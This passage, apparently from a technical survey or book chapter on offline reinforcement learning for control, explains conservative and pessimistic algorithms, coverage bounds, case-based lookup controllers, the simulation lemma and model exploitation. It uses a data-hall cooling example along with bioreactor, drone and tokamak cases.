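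Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, repeated the test on Atari video games, with ten million transitions from one partly trained player. Most existing methods did worse than that player, including some designed for fixed logs. An earlier study had found that standard algorithms do well on Atari logs, but it used 50 million steps from a player's whole training history, which contains the behaviour of many successive policies. For these games the team used a simpler form of BCQ that permits an action only if

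G(a | s) / max G(a′ | s) > τ,

where G is the estimated probability that the logging policy takes the action and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. This version matched or exceeded the player with its random exploration removed, and the team likened it to robust imitation.

When a log is large, the rule can exclude actions that have enough evidence behind them, because it measures only how unusual an action is. An action that operators chose 1% of the time has 1,800 entries in a log of 180,000. That may be ample evidence, but a threshold of 0.3 would still exclude the action.

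### Penalizing unsupported values

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave every action available but train the value estimates to be low where the log gives no support. The program minimizes

α · E[ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q̄(s) ] + ½ · E[ (Q(s, a) − target)² ].

The second term is the usual one and pulls the estimates towards their targets. In the first, the sum runs over all actions, Q̄(s) is the average estimate for the actions that the log contains in that state, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm of the summed exponentials smoothly approximates the maximum, so the penalty pushes down hardest on the action with the highest estimate. In the hot hall, with estimates of −3, −2 and −1, about two thirds of the downward pressure falls on low. High and medium are also pushed down, but their share of Q̄ pushes them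 back up, while low gets no upward push because the log has no entries for it in that state.

The method's main guarantee applies to a closely related penalty. If α is large enough, the policy's estimated value in every logged state is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. An operator could then treat a good estimate as a minimum. For simplicity, the proof assumes that every action appears at least once in every recorded state, so it does not cover the case of low fans. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to linear models and, within an idealized theory of training, to neural networks.

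They also show what the penalty does to the choice of policy. The program ends up maximizing the return calculated from the log, minus α times the (discounted) sum over visited states of

D = Σ π(a | s) · [π(a | s) / β(a | s) − 1],

where β is the logging policy. D is zero for a perfect copy, and it grows quickly when the new policy often takes an action that the old one rarely took. Suppose the log for the hot state contains high fans in 50% of entries, medium in 45% and low in 5%, and that low happened to earn −1 every time. With α = 0.1, the best policy under this objective still runs the fans low about a third of the time. With α = 1 it does so about 9% of the time. So the penalty discourages a dangerous action without excluding it, and the risk that remains depends on a number the designer chose.

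Kumar and colleagues use the same objective to derive a guarantee that, with high probability, the new policy is at most ζ worse than the logging policy. The sampling part of ζ shrinks with the square root of the number of entries per state but grows with 1/(1 − γ)². That factor is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99, so a controller that plans far ahead needs far more data for the same guarantee.

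In the experiments, the method helped most with logs that mixed several policies. On Hopper data that combined random and expert behaviour, it scored 110.5 on a scale where 100 is expert level, and no competing method scored above 11.1. On logs from a single policy, the differences were mostly small. However, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the method's scores fell as the share of random data rose on two simulated walking and running tasks. A likely reason is that random data makes good actions rarer in the log, which raises D for any policy that relies on them.

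### Pessimism in proportion to uncertainty

A controller can also be more pessimistic about actions with less evidence. It calculates a margin of error b for each action and chooses the action with the highest Q̂ − b, its value in a plausible bad case.

If rewards in the hot state lie between −100 and 0, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of error of about 136/√n for the average of n entries.

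| Fans | Entries | Average reward | Margin | Average minus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | −3 | 6.8 | −9.8 |
| Medium | 100 | −2 | 13.6 | −15.6 |
| Low | 1 | −1 | 136 | −137 |

The controller correctly avoids the low fan setting. But it also rejects medium in favour of high, the setting the operators used most, and would need about 300 entries for medium before choosing it. Sharper formulas give narrower margins when the recorded rewards vary little, but they can't remove the problem. Even 100 trials without a shutdown are compatible with a 3% risk of one, which by itself would lower the value of medium by about 3.

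The case for accepting this caution is a short proof. Let a* be the truly best action and â the one the pessimistic rule picks. If every true value lies within its margin, then

Q(â) ≥ Q̂(â) − b(â) ≥ Q̂(a*) − b(a*) ≥ Q(a*) − 2b(a*).

With pessimism, the controller loses at most twice the margin of the best action, however uncertain its estimates for the other actions are. Without pessimism, it can lose as much as the margin of the best action plus the margin of the action it wrongly picks. The margin for low fans is 136.

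Over many steps, a pessimistic method likewise only needs the log to cover what one good policy would do. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) contrasts this with methods without pessimism, whose guarantees require data on every policy the program might consider. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves that pessimism is the best possible approach in the worst case for problems with a certain linear structure. The proof doesn't assume that the log covers everything or that the new policy resembles the old one, but its bound is only useful where the log covers good behaviour.

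### Why size is no substitute for coverage

A *coverage coefficient* measures how well the log matches a policy's needs. Let d(s, a) be the probability of being in state s and taking action a at a given stage of an episode. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes the common version as

C* = max d*(s, a) / d_β(s, a),

where d* belongs to the best policy, d_β to the logging policy, and the maximum covers all states, actions and stages. If the best policy spends 10% of its time running the fans low in mild weather and the old operators did so 0.5% of the time, C* is at least 20.

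According to the survey, on the order of S·H²·C*/e² samples are enough to find a policy within an error of e of the best one, where S is the number of states and H is the number of steps. The log in the example would therefore need 20 times as many entries as a log produced by the best policy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound that matches what pessimistic methods achieve, up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm could succeed with much less data in the worst case.

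The type of log also affects how quickly more data reduces error. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) finds that in one-step problems, the error of the pessimistic rule falls as 1/N when the log comes from a near-expert and as 1/√N in general, where N is the number of logged samples. A hundred times more data then reduces the error by a factor of 100 in the first case and 10 in the second. For problems with many steps, the paper only conjectures that pessimism is optimal across this whole range of logs.

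If the log never contains an action the best policy would take, C* is infinite and no amount of data is enough. Suppose two halls are identical except that low fans in the hot state earn −1 in one and −100 in the other. Operators in both used only high and medium, so the logs are the same however many entries they hold. A program given this log must choose low with the same probability p in both halls. Compared with the best action, it loses 1 − p on average in the safe hall and 98p in the dangerous one. No value of p makes both losses zero. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) proves one of its lower bounds with a similar construction, in which any algorithm whose data contain no useful transitions is likely to choose badly in at least one of the possible environments.

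An infinite coefficient rules out a guarantee of coming close to the best policy, but the controller can still improve on its predecessors by choosing better among the actions they took. For example, if the operators alternated between high and medium, a controller that always chooses medium earns −2 where they averaged −2.5, and the log is enough to show this. Some summaries overstate the result, including *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which says that improvement is impossible without further assumptions when the coefficient is infinite.

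Some researchers make up for missing entries by assuming something about the shape of the value function. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a coefficient that compares how badly any candidate value function can violate the update equation under the new policy with how badly it does so on the log. This coefficient is never larger than the plain ratio of probabilities, and it can be finite when that ratio is infinite. The straight line in the hot hall is an assumption of this kind. If rewards were linear in fan speed, two recorded speeds would be enough to determine the reward at the third, but here they are not linear. Even a correct assumption about the shape may not be enough. *A Tutorial* (2025) presents a theorem in which the number of samples required grows at least as fast as (d/2)^H, for values that depend on d features over H steps. With ten features and an hour of five-minute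 steps, that is over 240 million samples.

### Should the controller stay close to the old policy?

In the table of margins, pessimism led the controller back to the operators' most common setting. Ni and colleagues argue that this is the wrong aim for a controller that keeps learning in service. If training reduces an action's probability to almost zero, the controller may never discover that the action was good. More reinforcement learning in operation doesn't reliably bring such actions back, and they cite studies of language models in which it mostly re-weighted behaviour the model already had. They add that a conservative policy can be brittle, because small errors will take it into states for which it has had hardly any training.

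Their 2026 proposal is to treat the offline policy as a starting point for adaptation. The policy should take into account what has happened since it went into service, keep some probability on untried but plausible actions, and change course if one turns out badly. One way to train it is to maximize the average return over all the environments that fit the log, weighted by their probability:

max over π of E[ J(π; M) ], with M drawn from P(M | log).

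Here J is the policy's return in environment M. Suppose that, given the log and general knowledge of cooling, low fans have a 90% chance of being safe (−1) and a 10% chance of causing a shutdown (−100). Trying them once has an expected reward of −10.9, which is 8.9 worse than medium. If they prove safe, the controller gains 1 on every later visit to the hot state by choosing low instead of medium. Ignoring discounting, the expected gains make up for the expected loss after about ten more visits, but a pessimistic controller would never try low fans.

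The evidence for the proposal is still limited. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) proves that a coverage coefficient averaged over plausible environments is never larger than the worst-case coefficient. Ni and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that planning many steps ahead can control overestimation without an explicit penalty. But they acknowledge that overestimation becomes a major problem again once conservatism is relaxed. They also acknowledge that most tests of adaptability have used very simple problems or illustrative task changes, and that adaptive policies largely lack guarantees. They accept that conservatism suits high-stakes settings and that some of it may remain necessary.

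The disagreement is over whether later savings can justify a shutdown. The calculation about low fan speeds assumes they can, counting a shutdown as a penalty of 100 that savings can offset. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* rejects that trade on live equipment and trains its controller on prediction models instead. The trade is harder to defend in medicine, since a patient who dies in a trial gains nothing from the policy's later improvement. The argument for adaptation is strong when a failed trial only warms an aisle by a degree, but when the harm is irreversible, the controller needs good evidence before the trial, which a willingness to adapt can't supply if the log lacks it.

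Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, makes the medical case for pessimism and also shows how hard it is to test. The method measures U, the average distance from each recorded combination of state and action to its ten nearest neighbours in the log, rescaled so that the most typical 30% of entries have a value of zero or less. It then trains on the reduced reward

r − λ · max(0, U),

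where λ itself increases with U. On one set of Hopper data this raised the average score from 80 to 99 and made results much more consistent between runs. On hospital records of sepsis patients, the policy agreed with clinicians in 86% of final treatment steps, compared with 75% for the same algorithm without the penalty. Over all steps, however, agreement fell from 69% to 64%, and the doses strayed slightly further from the clinicians'.

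These figures don't show whether patients would have done better. The reported gain in treatment value comes from the program's own estimates, which extrapolation error corrupts. The penalty also lowers the value of rare treatments that are in the record, whether they saved a patient or were mistakes.

### Offline learning under a safety limit

Pessimism protects against wrong estimates, but a policy whose return is estimated accurately can still be dangerous if the reward penalizes harm too lightly. Some methods therefore record harm separately from reward and look for the policy with the highest expected return whose expected harm stays within a limit d. In practice, the program maximizes return minus λ times harm, and raises λ whenever harm exceeds the limit.

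This normally requires a cost for every entry in the log, but many real logs only show when a supervisor or safety system stopped the episode. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) spreads that single signal over the preceding steps. A network reads each episode from the start and predicts its final cost. Whenever a step raises the prediction, the increase becomes that step's cost, and a correction at the end makes the costs add up to the original signal. A version of BCQ with a cost budget then learns from the relabelled log.

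In simulated motorway driving and with a simulated robot arm, this method cut violations roughly fivefold, with no statistically significant loss of return. It also held up better than the alternatives when the team shifted the stop signals by up to 15 steps or reversed the labels of 20% of the episodes. The team tried several budgets for each method, trained three policies for each, and reported the one with the fewest violations. This probably makes the results look better than an operator could expect, since an operator with only a log may have no reliable way to identify that policy in advance. Gelo and colleagues note that the costs reflect statistical association rather than cause, and that a log with few safe episodes may not be enough to learn a safe policy.

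A budget on *expected* cost also permits some violations. If each shutdown counts as a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01 per day, a controller can shut the hall down about once every 100 days and stay within budget.

The main result on real equipment is still the production trial by Zhan and colleagues, whose method used a temperature penalty in the reward instead of a separate cost budget.

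## Looking up similar past cases

A controller that looks up similar past cases searches its stored history at every step, whereas one with a fitted value function no longer needs that history after training. An engineer can therefore inspect the cases behind any decision the lookup controller makes. The danger is that the search may return cases that differ from the present one in important ways.

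At each step, the controller

1. encodes the current measurements as a list of numbers, s;
2. calculates the distance from s to the stored cases and picks the k nearest;
3. averages what followed each action in those cases, or fits a small model to them;
4. takes the action with the best estimate.

Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, describe a simple version. Their controller keeps a table with one return for each state and action it has tried. If the current state and action are in the table, it uses the stored return. Otherwise it averages over the k nearest states s₁ … sₖ in which it took that action:

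Q(s, a) ≈ (1/k) · Σ Q(sᵢ, a)

The search runs separately for each action, which can lead to unsafe choices. Suppose the record for the hot hall includes high and medium fan speeds on hot afternoons, with returns of −3 and −2, but low speed only on winter nights, with a return of −1. On a hot afternoon, the k nearest cases for low speed are then all winter nights. Their average return is −1, the highest of the three, so the controller runs the fans low in a hot hall. Extrapolation error occurs again here, even without a neural network, because the formula produces an estimate however far away the k cases are.

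### What counts as near

Suppose it is 38 °C outside, the servers are at 90% load, and the record holds two past cases. The usual (Euclidean) distance between the current conditions and a past case is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

| Stored case | Distance with load in percent | Distance with load as a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 °C, 88% load | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| 37 °C, 40% load | 50.0 | 1.1 |

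When load is measured in percent, the controller picks the first case and returns a fan setting meant for weather eight degrees milder. It picks the other case if load is written as a fraction, with 0.9 in place of 90%, although nothing about the hall has changed.

A common remedy is to divide each measurement by its standard deviation in the record. This removes the effect of units but doesn't account for how much each measurement affects cooling, so a humidity sensor in a corridor would count as much as the server load.

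Scaling each measurement by its effect on the right action is better, if engineers know that effect. Suppose each extra degree outside calls for 3 more percentage points of fan speed, and each extra point of load calls for 0.2 more. The distances become 24.0 for the first case and 10.4 for the second, so the second is nearer. But neither case's fan setting is fit to copy, because the first is 24 points too low for the present conditions and the second is still 13 points too low.

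The controller therefore also needs a maximum distance, beyond which it leaves the decision to a fallback controller. With a limit of 5 on this scale, it would reject both cases. Engineers can choose the limit by removing each day from the record in turn and checking how the error in the retrieved setting grows with distance. The drawback of a tight limit is that the controller will resort to the fallback most often in rare conditions.

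A distance limit also can't detect a change that no sensor measures. If the filters have clogged, a hot afternoon may still match a stored one at a distance of zero, but the stored fan speed will no longer move enough air.

With more sensors, irrelevant differences can outweigh the important ones. Suppose there are 80 readings, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and only one matters. If the other 79 vary independently, they add about 158 to the squared distance between two typical situations, and this amount varies between stored cases with a standard deviation of about 22. A large difference of 3 in the reading that matters adds only 9, so the nearest stored case may well differ greatly from the current situation in that reading.

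Storing more cases helps only slowly. Hauser (2016, *Proceedings of the 1st International Workshop on Robot Learning and Planning*) finds that in the worst case the number of stored examples needed grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the problem. With ten levels per variable, a full grid needs 100 cases for two variables and a million for six.

The other option is to compress the measurements before comparing them. Blundell and colleagues tried two ways of compressing video-game images. The first, a random projection, multiplies the image by a fixed random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. This approximately preserves the distances between images, so differences that don't matter, such as a scrolling background, still affect the comparison. The second used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them.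 It can pick out features such as the positions of objects.

A learned encoding can also work poorly on states that its training data doesn't cover. The team trained the autoencoder on a million frames from a program that pressed buttons at random. The two encodings worked about equally well in most of the Atari games they tried, but the learned one did noticeably worse in Frostbite. The researchers suggest that the training images were poor because random play never got far into the game. Similarly, an encoder trained on a cooling log from mild weather might give two quite different heatwave states almost the same numbers, and a distance limit based on those numbers would not reveal the mistake.

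### Remembering only the best return

When episodic control repeats an action in a recorded state, it updates the table by the rule

Q(s, a) ← max{ Q(s, a), R },

where R is the return that followed this time. The table thus holds the best return ever seen, not the average. If the same actions always have the same results, this makes sense, because a sequence that once earned a high return will earn it again.

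The Atari games in the tests have this property. They start from one of only thirty states, and between 10% and 60% of the state-action pairs, depending on the game, exactly matched an entry in the table. Episodic control learned faster at first than the deep-learning methods in all five games, though some of those methods eventually overtook it in two. In three-dimensional mazes, where fewer than 0.1% of lookups matched exactly, it still quickly learned to collect apples, but a conventional learner eventually collected them more efficiently. The mazes were also deterministic once a run had begun, so these results are little evidence of how episodic control would perform in a system with random outcomes.

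Suppose an action returns +10 one time in ten and −10 otherwise, for a mean of −8, and a safe action always returns +5. The chance of at least one +10 in 20 trials is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

So after 20 trials, the table will probably list the gamble at +10, and the controller will choose it over the safe action, losing 13 on average each time. The average return over the same trials would almost certainly be well below zero. The error becomes more likely with more experience, reaching a probability of 99.5% after 50 trials.

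Averaging over neighbours doesn't solve this, because each neighbour's entry is also its own highest return so far. If the controller has tried the gamble at least 14 times in every neighbouring state, the expected average exceeds 5.

Blundell and colleagues write that because a stored value can never fall, the rule is unsuited to rational choice in random environments and would make the controller strongly risk-seeking. They tried storing the latest return instead, which is less optimistic, but it did worse in preliminary experiments. Storing the maximum also causes problems when the environment changes. If a fan setting once earned −2 and now earns −6 because the filters are dirty, the table still holds −2 until the controller discards the entry.

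One response is to use the table mainly early in training. *Two-Memory Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one action always earns 10 and another earns −10 or +20 with equal probability, for a mean of 5. Episodic control stores 20 for the second action and keeps choosing it. Ordinary Q-learning takes longer but finds the better action. The combined program picks one of the two methods at the start of each episode, and usually shifts from episodic control to Q-learning as training goes on. In evaluation, it uses the method with the higher average score over that method's last 50 episodes. Yang and colleagues report that the combination beat each method alone in simplified Atari games. In a physical plant, though, the controller would be most likely to choose risky actions in its first weeks, when the operators know least about it.

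A best-return table also erases failures. In the example with 20 trials, the table keeps no record of about 18 outcomes of −10 once a single +10 has occurred. A designer could keep a separate list of failures and lower the estimate of any candidate action that resembles one. This would flag the gamble almost immediately, but it would be much less effective against rare accidents. If an action has a 1% risk of shutting the hall down in each trial, there is an 82% chance that 20 trials will produce no failure to store.

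The search for failures can also miss a relevant case. Suppose a fan setting caused a shutdown at 37 °C and 40% load. The same setting is probably at least as dangerous at 38 °C and 90% load, but the unscaled distance between the two cases is about 50, so the search would leave the failure out. If engineers know that more heat and load only increase the danger, they can program the search to count any failure of the same setting at a lower temperature and load, whatever the distance.

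### Just-in-time learning in cell culture

In the process industries, engineers call this kind of lookup just-in-time or lazy learning, because the program fits a model only when it has to give an answer. They often use it to estimate quantities that are slow to measure. For example, drug makers who grow cells in a bioreactor need to know the concentrations of glucose, lactate and ammonium, but laboratory staff measure these only once or twice a day. A Raman spectrometer, which records how the culture scatters laser light, produces a spectrum about every 50 minutes, and a program has to convert it into concentrations.

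Khuat, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Deploying Adaptive Machine Learning Agents with Limited Data*, tested this on three industrial bioreactor runs. Their library held over 600 samples from 34 earlier runs. For each new spectrum, the program always selects the 30 samples with the nearest spectra, even if none of them is close. It fits a model to those samples alone, makes its prediction and discards the model.

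The first test run used familiar nutrients, but a mistake in adding glucose raised its concentration to about four times the standard level. The other two runs, with cell lines A and B, used new nutrient mixtures and feeding schedules. The team compared a fixed library with one that gained each laboratory measurement as it arrived. They made the same comparison for a single model trained on all 34 runs. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the range of true values in the run.

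| Run | Quantity | Lookup, fixed library | Lookup, updated library | Single model, fixed | Single model, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose mistake | Glucose | 19.8 | 2.2 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| | Lactate | 8.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| | Ammonium | 15.2 | 9.7 | 29.0 | 9.8 |
| New nutrients, line A | Glucose | 18.2 | 5.5 | 20.8 | 7.2 |
| | Lactate | 35.0 | 2.2 | 20.1 | 3.5 |
| | Ammonium | 32.8 | 4.0 | 37.4 | 4.2 |
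| New nutrients, line B | Glucose | 13.2 | 4.8 | 17.3 | 6.5 |
| | Lactate | 22.6 | 4.1 | 23.1 | 4.4 |
| | Ammonium | 26.1 | 7.9 | 47.3 | 9.1 |

With a fixed library, lookup did badly in unfamiliar conditions. Its lactate predictions for line A were less accurate than always predicting the run's average. When neither received updates, lookup was no safer than the single model. After the glucose mistake, its glucose error was almost three times the single model's, perhaps because 30 samples from normal operation are a poor basis for extrapolating to such high concentrations.

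A few new samples made a large difference. At two measurements a day, a run adds about 14 samples in a week, which could make up nearly half of the 30 nearest samples. With updates, lookup beat the retrained single model on all six comparisons with new nutrients. Khuat and colleagues attribute this to the influence of the old data, which slows the single model's adaptation. They also found that the new nutrients changed the relationship between spectrum and concentration. A stored spectrum could therefore be close to the new one but have a different concentration, so a distance limit would have caught only some of the errors.

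The advantage of lookup depends on how varied the runs are. *Learning From Limited Data and Feedback for Cell Culture Process Monitoring* (Peng, Khuat and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on a wider range of data. On the 34 earlier runs, lookup and a retrained single model each ranked first for three of nine quantities, and repeating the last laboratory value ranked first for the other three. In simulated penicillin production, where the batches were much alike, the retrained model had an average error of 0.9% of the range, compared with 1.7% for the best version of lookup.

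Lookup gave poor, flat predictions early in the simulated batches. Peng and colleagues suggest that the spectra were mostly noise while there was hardly any penicillin, so the search retrieved irrelevant samples. The results were inconclusive on a third dataset, which had no spectra. The distance calculation for that dataset gave every measurement equal weight, and Peng and colleagues think that giving more weight to the time since the start of the run might have helped. Their paper also reports two runs with new nutrients, but the figures match those for lines A and B in the table, so they don't provide independent confirmation.

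All of these programs predict concentrations but don't control the process. In the review *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications*, Peng, Khuat and colleagues (2025) expect such estimates to support automatic control, and a wrong estimate could then change how much glucose the cells receive. Updating would also be less effective for a controller that looks up actions. A laboratory measurement corrects a prediction program whatever it predicted, but a controller's new entries record only the results of actions it took, so they don't correct its estimates for actions it avoids.

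### Checking a stored solution before reusing it

Some controllers store solved control problems instead of past outcomes. They use model-predictive control, which makes a new plan at every step. Finding the best plan can take longer than the time available, so the controller starts from a rough plan and improves it until it has to act.

A controller usually starts from its previous plan, shifted forward by one step. *Online learning with stability guarantees* (Schwenkel, Gharbi and colleagues, 2018) adds a second candidate built from stored plans for nearby states. The controller uses its model to calculate the cost of both, and starts from the second candidate only if its cost is no higher than the shifted plan's. If the shifted plan has a cost of 12, for example, the controller would use a second candidate with a cost of 9 but not one with a cost of 15.

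This comparison is the basis of a stability guarantee. Let J be the predicted cost of the current plan and l the cost of the present step. Under the method's assumptions, the shifted plan costs at most J − l, so

cost of the chosen start ≤ cost of the shifted plan ≤ J − l.

Further optimization never raises the cost, so the cost keeps falling until the system reaches its target. This holds however plans are built from memory, so even a badly chosen distance measure can't make the system unstable. At worst, the memory fails to improve on the shifted plan.

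The guarantee requires the system to follow the model exactly, without outside disturbances. The cost must be zero at the target and grow without limit with distance from it. The shifted plan must lower the cost by at least l at every step, and each round of optimization must lower it further unless the plan is already optimal. Schwenkel and colleagues note that these conditions are much harder to ensure for nonlinear systems. They also show that the plans approach the best possible ones only for states to which the system keeps returning. A hall with clogged filters does not follow the model exactly, so the calculated cost of a stored plan with slow fans would be too low, and the plan would pass the check.

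"Experience-driven Predictive Control" (Desaraju and Michael, *Proceedings of the 1st International Workshop on Robot Learning and Planning*) describes a controller that updates its model during operation to account for changing dynamics. For each problem it solves, the controller stores which limits were binding, such as a motor at maximum torque. Before reusing a solution, it recalculates the control rule with the current model and checks whether that rule is optimal for the current state. If no stored solution passes, a simpler controller takes over while the program solves the new problem and stores the result.

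They tested the design on a simulated quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, flying ten laps through a region where an outside force twisted it. The controller learned 22 solutions and needed the interim controller only in the early laps. A search took an average of 0.29 of the 5 milliseconds available. Once the controller had enough experience, its largest tracking errors were on average 27% smaller than those of a standard adaptive controller.

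The controller remains vulnerable when the drone first enters new conditions. If the learned part of the model is very uncertain, the software keeps its previous estimate of the disturbance, which may come from calm air. In a longer simulated flight with random paths, the estimate took more than 1.5 seconds to adjust after early entries into the disturbed region, compared with about half a second after later ones. The optimality test uses the same model, so during that delay it can accept a stored solution that is wrong for the actual forces on the drone.

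## Training on simulated histories

A simulator can produce episodes that are missing from a data hall's log, such as a heatwave that has never occurred or fans running at a speed no operator has tried, without putting any server at risk. But every entry in a simulated history is a prediction, so a controller that learns from it also learns the simulator's errors.

### Hand-built and fitted simulators

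Engineers write some simulators by hand from physical laws, as Meta did for its cooling controller, and make others by fitting a model, usually a neural network, to a real log. A hand-built simulator may leave out something important, but it can be right outside the range of the log because physical laws such as energy balance hold at every fan speed. A fitted model is based only on the log, so where the log has gaps, its predictions are whatever the fitted function happens to give. Fitting also introduces errors, even where data is plentiful.

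In the earlier example of a PID loop, the log fitted a false rule just as well as the true one. Under the false rule, the hall sheds half its excess heat by itself and the fans do nothing. A simulator built on that rule could produce a million new entries, and in all of them the hall would cool without any extra fan speed. The simulated history would be far larger than the log but contain no more information about the real hall.

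Many simulators combine physical equations with parts fitted to data. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two common gaps in the physics of a working data centre. In some cases, engineers have the right equation but not its constants. The coefficient in the cube law for fan power, for example, differs between installations and has to be estimated from measurements. In other cases, the equation lacks a term, such as heat from sunlight through windows or from staff, and a network can learn the difference between the equation's predictions and the measurements. Both corrections depend on operating data, which Wang and colleagues note covers only limited ranges. Outside those ranges, a learned correction could make a sound equation less accurate.

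### The simulation lemma

A standard result, the *simulation lemma*, limits how far a policy's value in a simulator can be from its value in reality. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002. Let T be the real dynamics and T̂ the simulator's, and suppose that for every state and action

Σ |T(s′ | s, a) − T̂(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε,

summed over next states. If an action really leaves the hall warm 10% of the time and the simulator puts this at 9.5%, with a normal temperature the only alternative, the sum is 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01. The simulator has then misplaced half of that, or 0.5% of the probability. Let ε_R be the largest error in the expected reward at one step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the classic bound is

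|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε / (2(1 − γ)²),

where V is the policy's true value and V̂ its value in the simulator. With exact rewards, the first term disappears. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the second is 49.5, when the highest possible value is 100.

The second term comes from adding up misplaced probability. After t steps, the simulator can have misplaced at most tε/2 of the probability, and each misplaced unit changes the reward at that step by at most 1. Summing γᵗ · tε/2 over all steps gives the second term. It contains 1/(1 − γ) squared because a longer horizon gives errors more time to build up and more steps at which they affect the reward.

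This count is too pessimistic over long periods. With ε = 0.01, it treats all the probability as misplaced after 200 steps, and more than all of it after that. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track the share of probability on which the simulator and reality still agree. That share shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ε/2 at each step, so 37% or more remains after 200 steps. With exact rewards, their bound is

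|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)),

which gives 33.1 for the same numbers. They also show that no smaller bound holds in general.

Their proof uses a pair of two-state environments, which can be thought of as simulated and real versions of a data hall. The hall earns 1 at every step while it runs and nothing after it shuts down. Its value is 100 in the simulator, where it never shuts down, but 66.9 in reality, where it has a 0.5% chance of shutting down at each step. With five-minute steps, this error of half a percentage point means the simulator misses a 76% chance of a shutdown within a day. Such errors do less damage in most systems, because the systems recover from a bad step or the errors partly cancel.

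A policy that is optimal in the simulator can be worse than the policy that is best in reality by up to twice the bound on the simulator's error in estimating a policy's value. This is because the simulator may undervalue the best policy by the full bound and overvalue the chosen policy by the same amount.

The lemma also assumes a limit on the simulator's error in *every* state and action, which nobody can check against a log that omits some of them. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version for fitted models, which uses the model's error on the distribution of the logged data and adds a term for the distance between the new policy and the logging policy. The guarantee can therefore be weak for a controller that behaves differently from the old operators, even if the simulator fits their log well.

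### Why training finds the errors

Training compares huge numbers of policies and keeps those with the highest simulated return, so it favours policies whose return the simulator overestimates. A worst case therefore matters more than it would if policies encountered the simulator's errors only by chance.

Suppose a simulator is accurate at fan speeds of 40% and above, but leaves out the hot exhaust air that flows back over the racks at lower speeds. An engineer who tests it at a random speed between 30% and 100% will find nothing wrong six times out of seven. But a controller trained on it will favour 30%, because the fans use an eighth as much power at that speed as at 60% and the simulated aisle stays cool. Errors in the other direction are less dangerous. If the simulator wrongly predicts overheating at 50%, the controller avoids that speed and wastes some electricity.

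Researchers call this *model exploitation*. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it as a reversed ranking, in which policy A is better than policy B in reality but worse in the model. The paper proves that such a pair exists whenever the available policies include all slight variations of some policy, unless the model's ranking of all policies matches the real one exactly or the model assigns them all the same value. In the proof, if some small change to a policy raises its value in the model and lowers it in reality, or vice versa, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere, the two rankings must be identical. The result applies even to policies that are close to optimal, so better training doesn't remove the problem.

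The theorem covers systems with finitely many states and actions, and the reversal it guarantees may be too small to matter. The paper therefore also asks when a reversal can exceed a tolerance m in both environments. If δ is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces at any step (ε/2 above), no reversal that large is possible as long as 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that the controller looks ahead, is at most

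H = ½ · [1 + m + √((1 − m)² + 4m/δ)].

For δ = 0.005 and m = 1 (the most a single step can earn), H is about 15 steps, or 75 minutes in the data hall. A controller with γ = 0.99 looks ahead about 100 steps, and over that horizon the formula allows reversals of up to 33.1. That figure matches Lobel and Parr's because the proof uses their bound.

### A fusion controller trained on 18 years of logs

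A tokamak confines hot plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field and is a leading candidate for fusion power. In *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Control*, Char, Abbate and colleagues (2023) trained a controller for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Each run, or "shot", is extremely expensive, and physics simulators are slow and inaccurate for many aspects of the plasma. So the team used 15,534 shots from 18 years of logs, or about 269,000 steps of a tenth of a second each. They fitted neural networks to predict the plasma's next state, then trained the controller using those networks as the simulator.

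The controller sets the total power and torque of eight beams that inject particles into the plasma. It has a target for β_N, the normalized ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, and another for the difference in rotation speed between two places in the plasma. The reward falls with the squared distance from each target.

The simulator did not fit new data well. On the most recent tenth of the shots, it explained 46% of the variance in β_N one step ahead and 33% on average across all outputs. It was also overconfident, which Char and colleagues attribute partly to real differences between recent and older shots. Its predictions occasionally grew to extreme values, so the team limited the simulated plasma's state and rate of change to the middle 95% of values in the data. This stabilized the simulation but also kept it from reproducing extremes that the real plasma can reach.

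To prepare for mismatch, the team trained the controller on many fitted versions of the networks, drawn at random. They did not penalize uncertain predictions, because tuning the penalty's strength would have required trying controllers on the machine. They also judged that their model, unlike most fitted models, was often accurate for a whole shot.

The first test on the machine used the simulator, without the learned controller, to choose one constant setting for power and one for torque. The plasma closely matched its β_N target of 1.75. The difference in rotation speed was larger than in the reference shot but fell short of its target.

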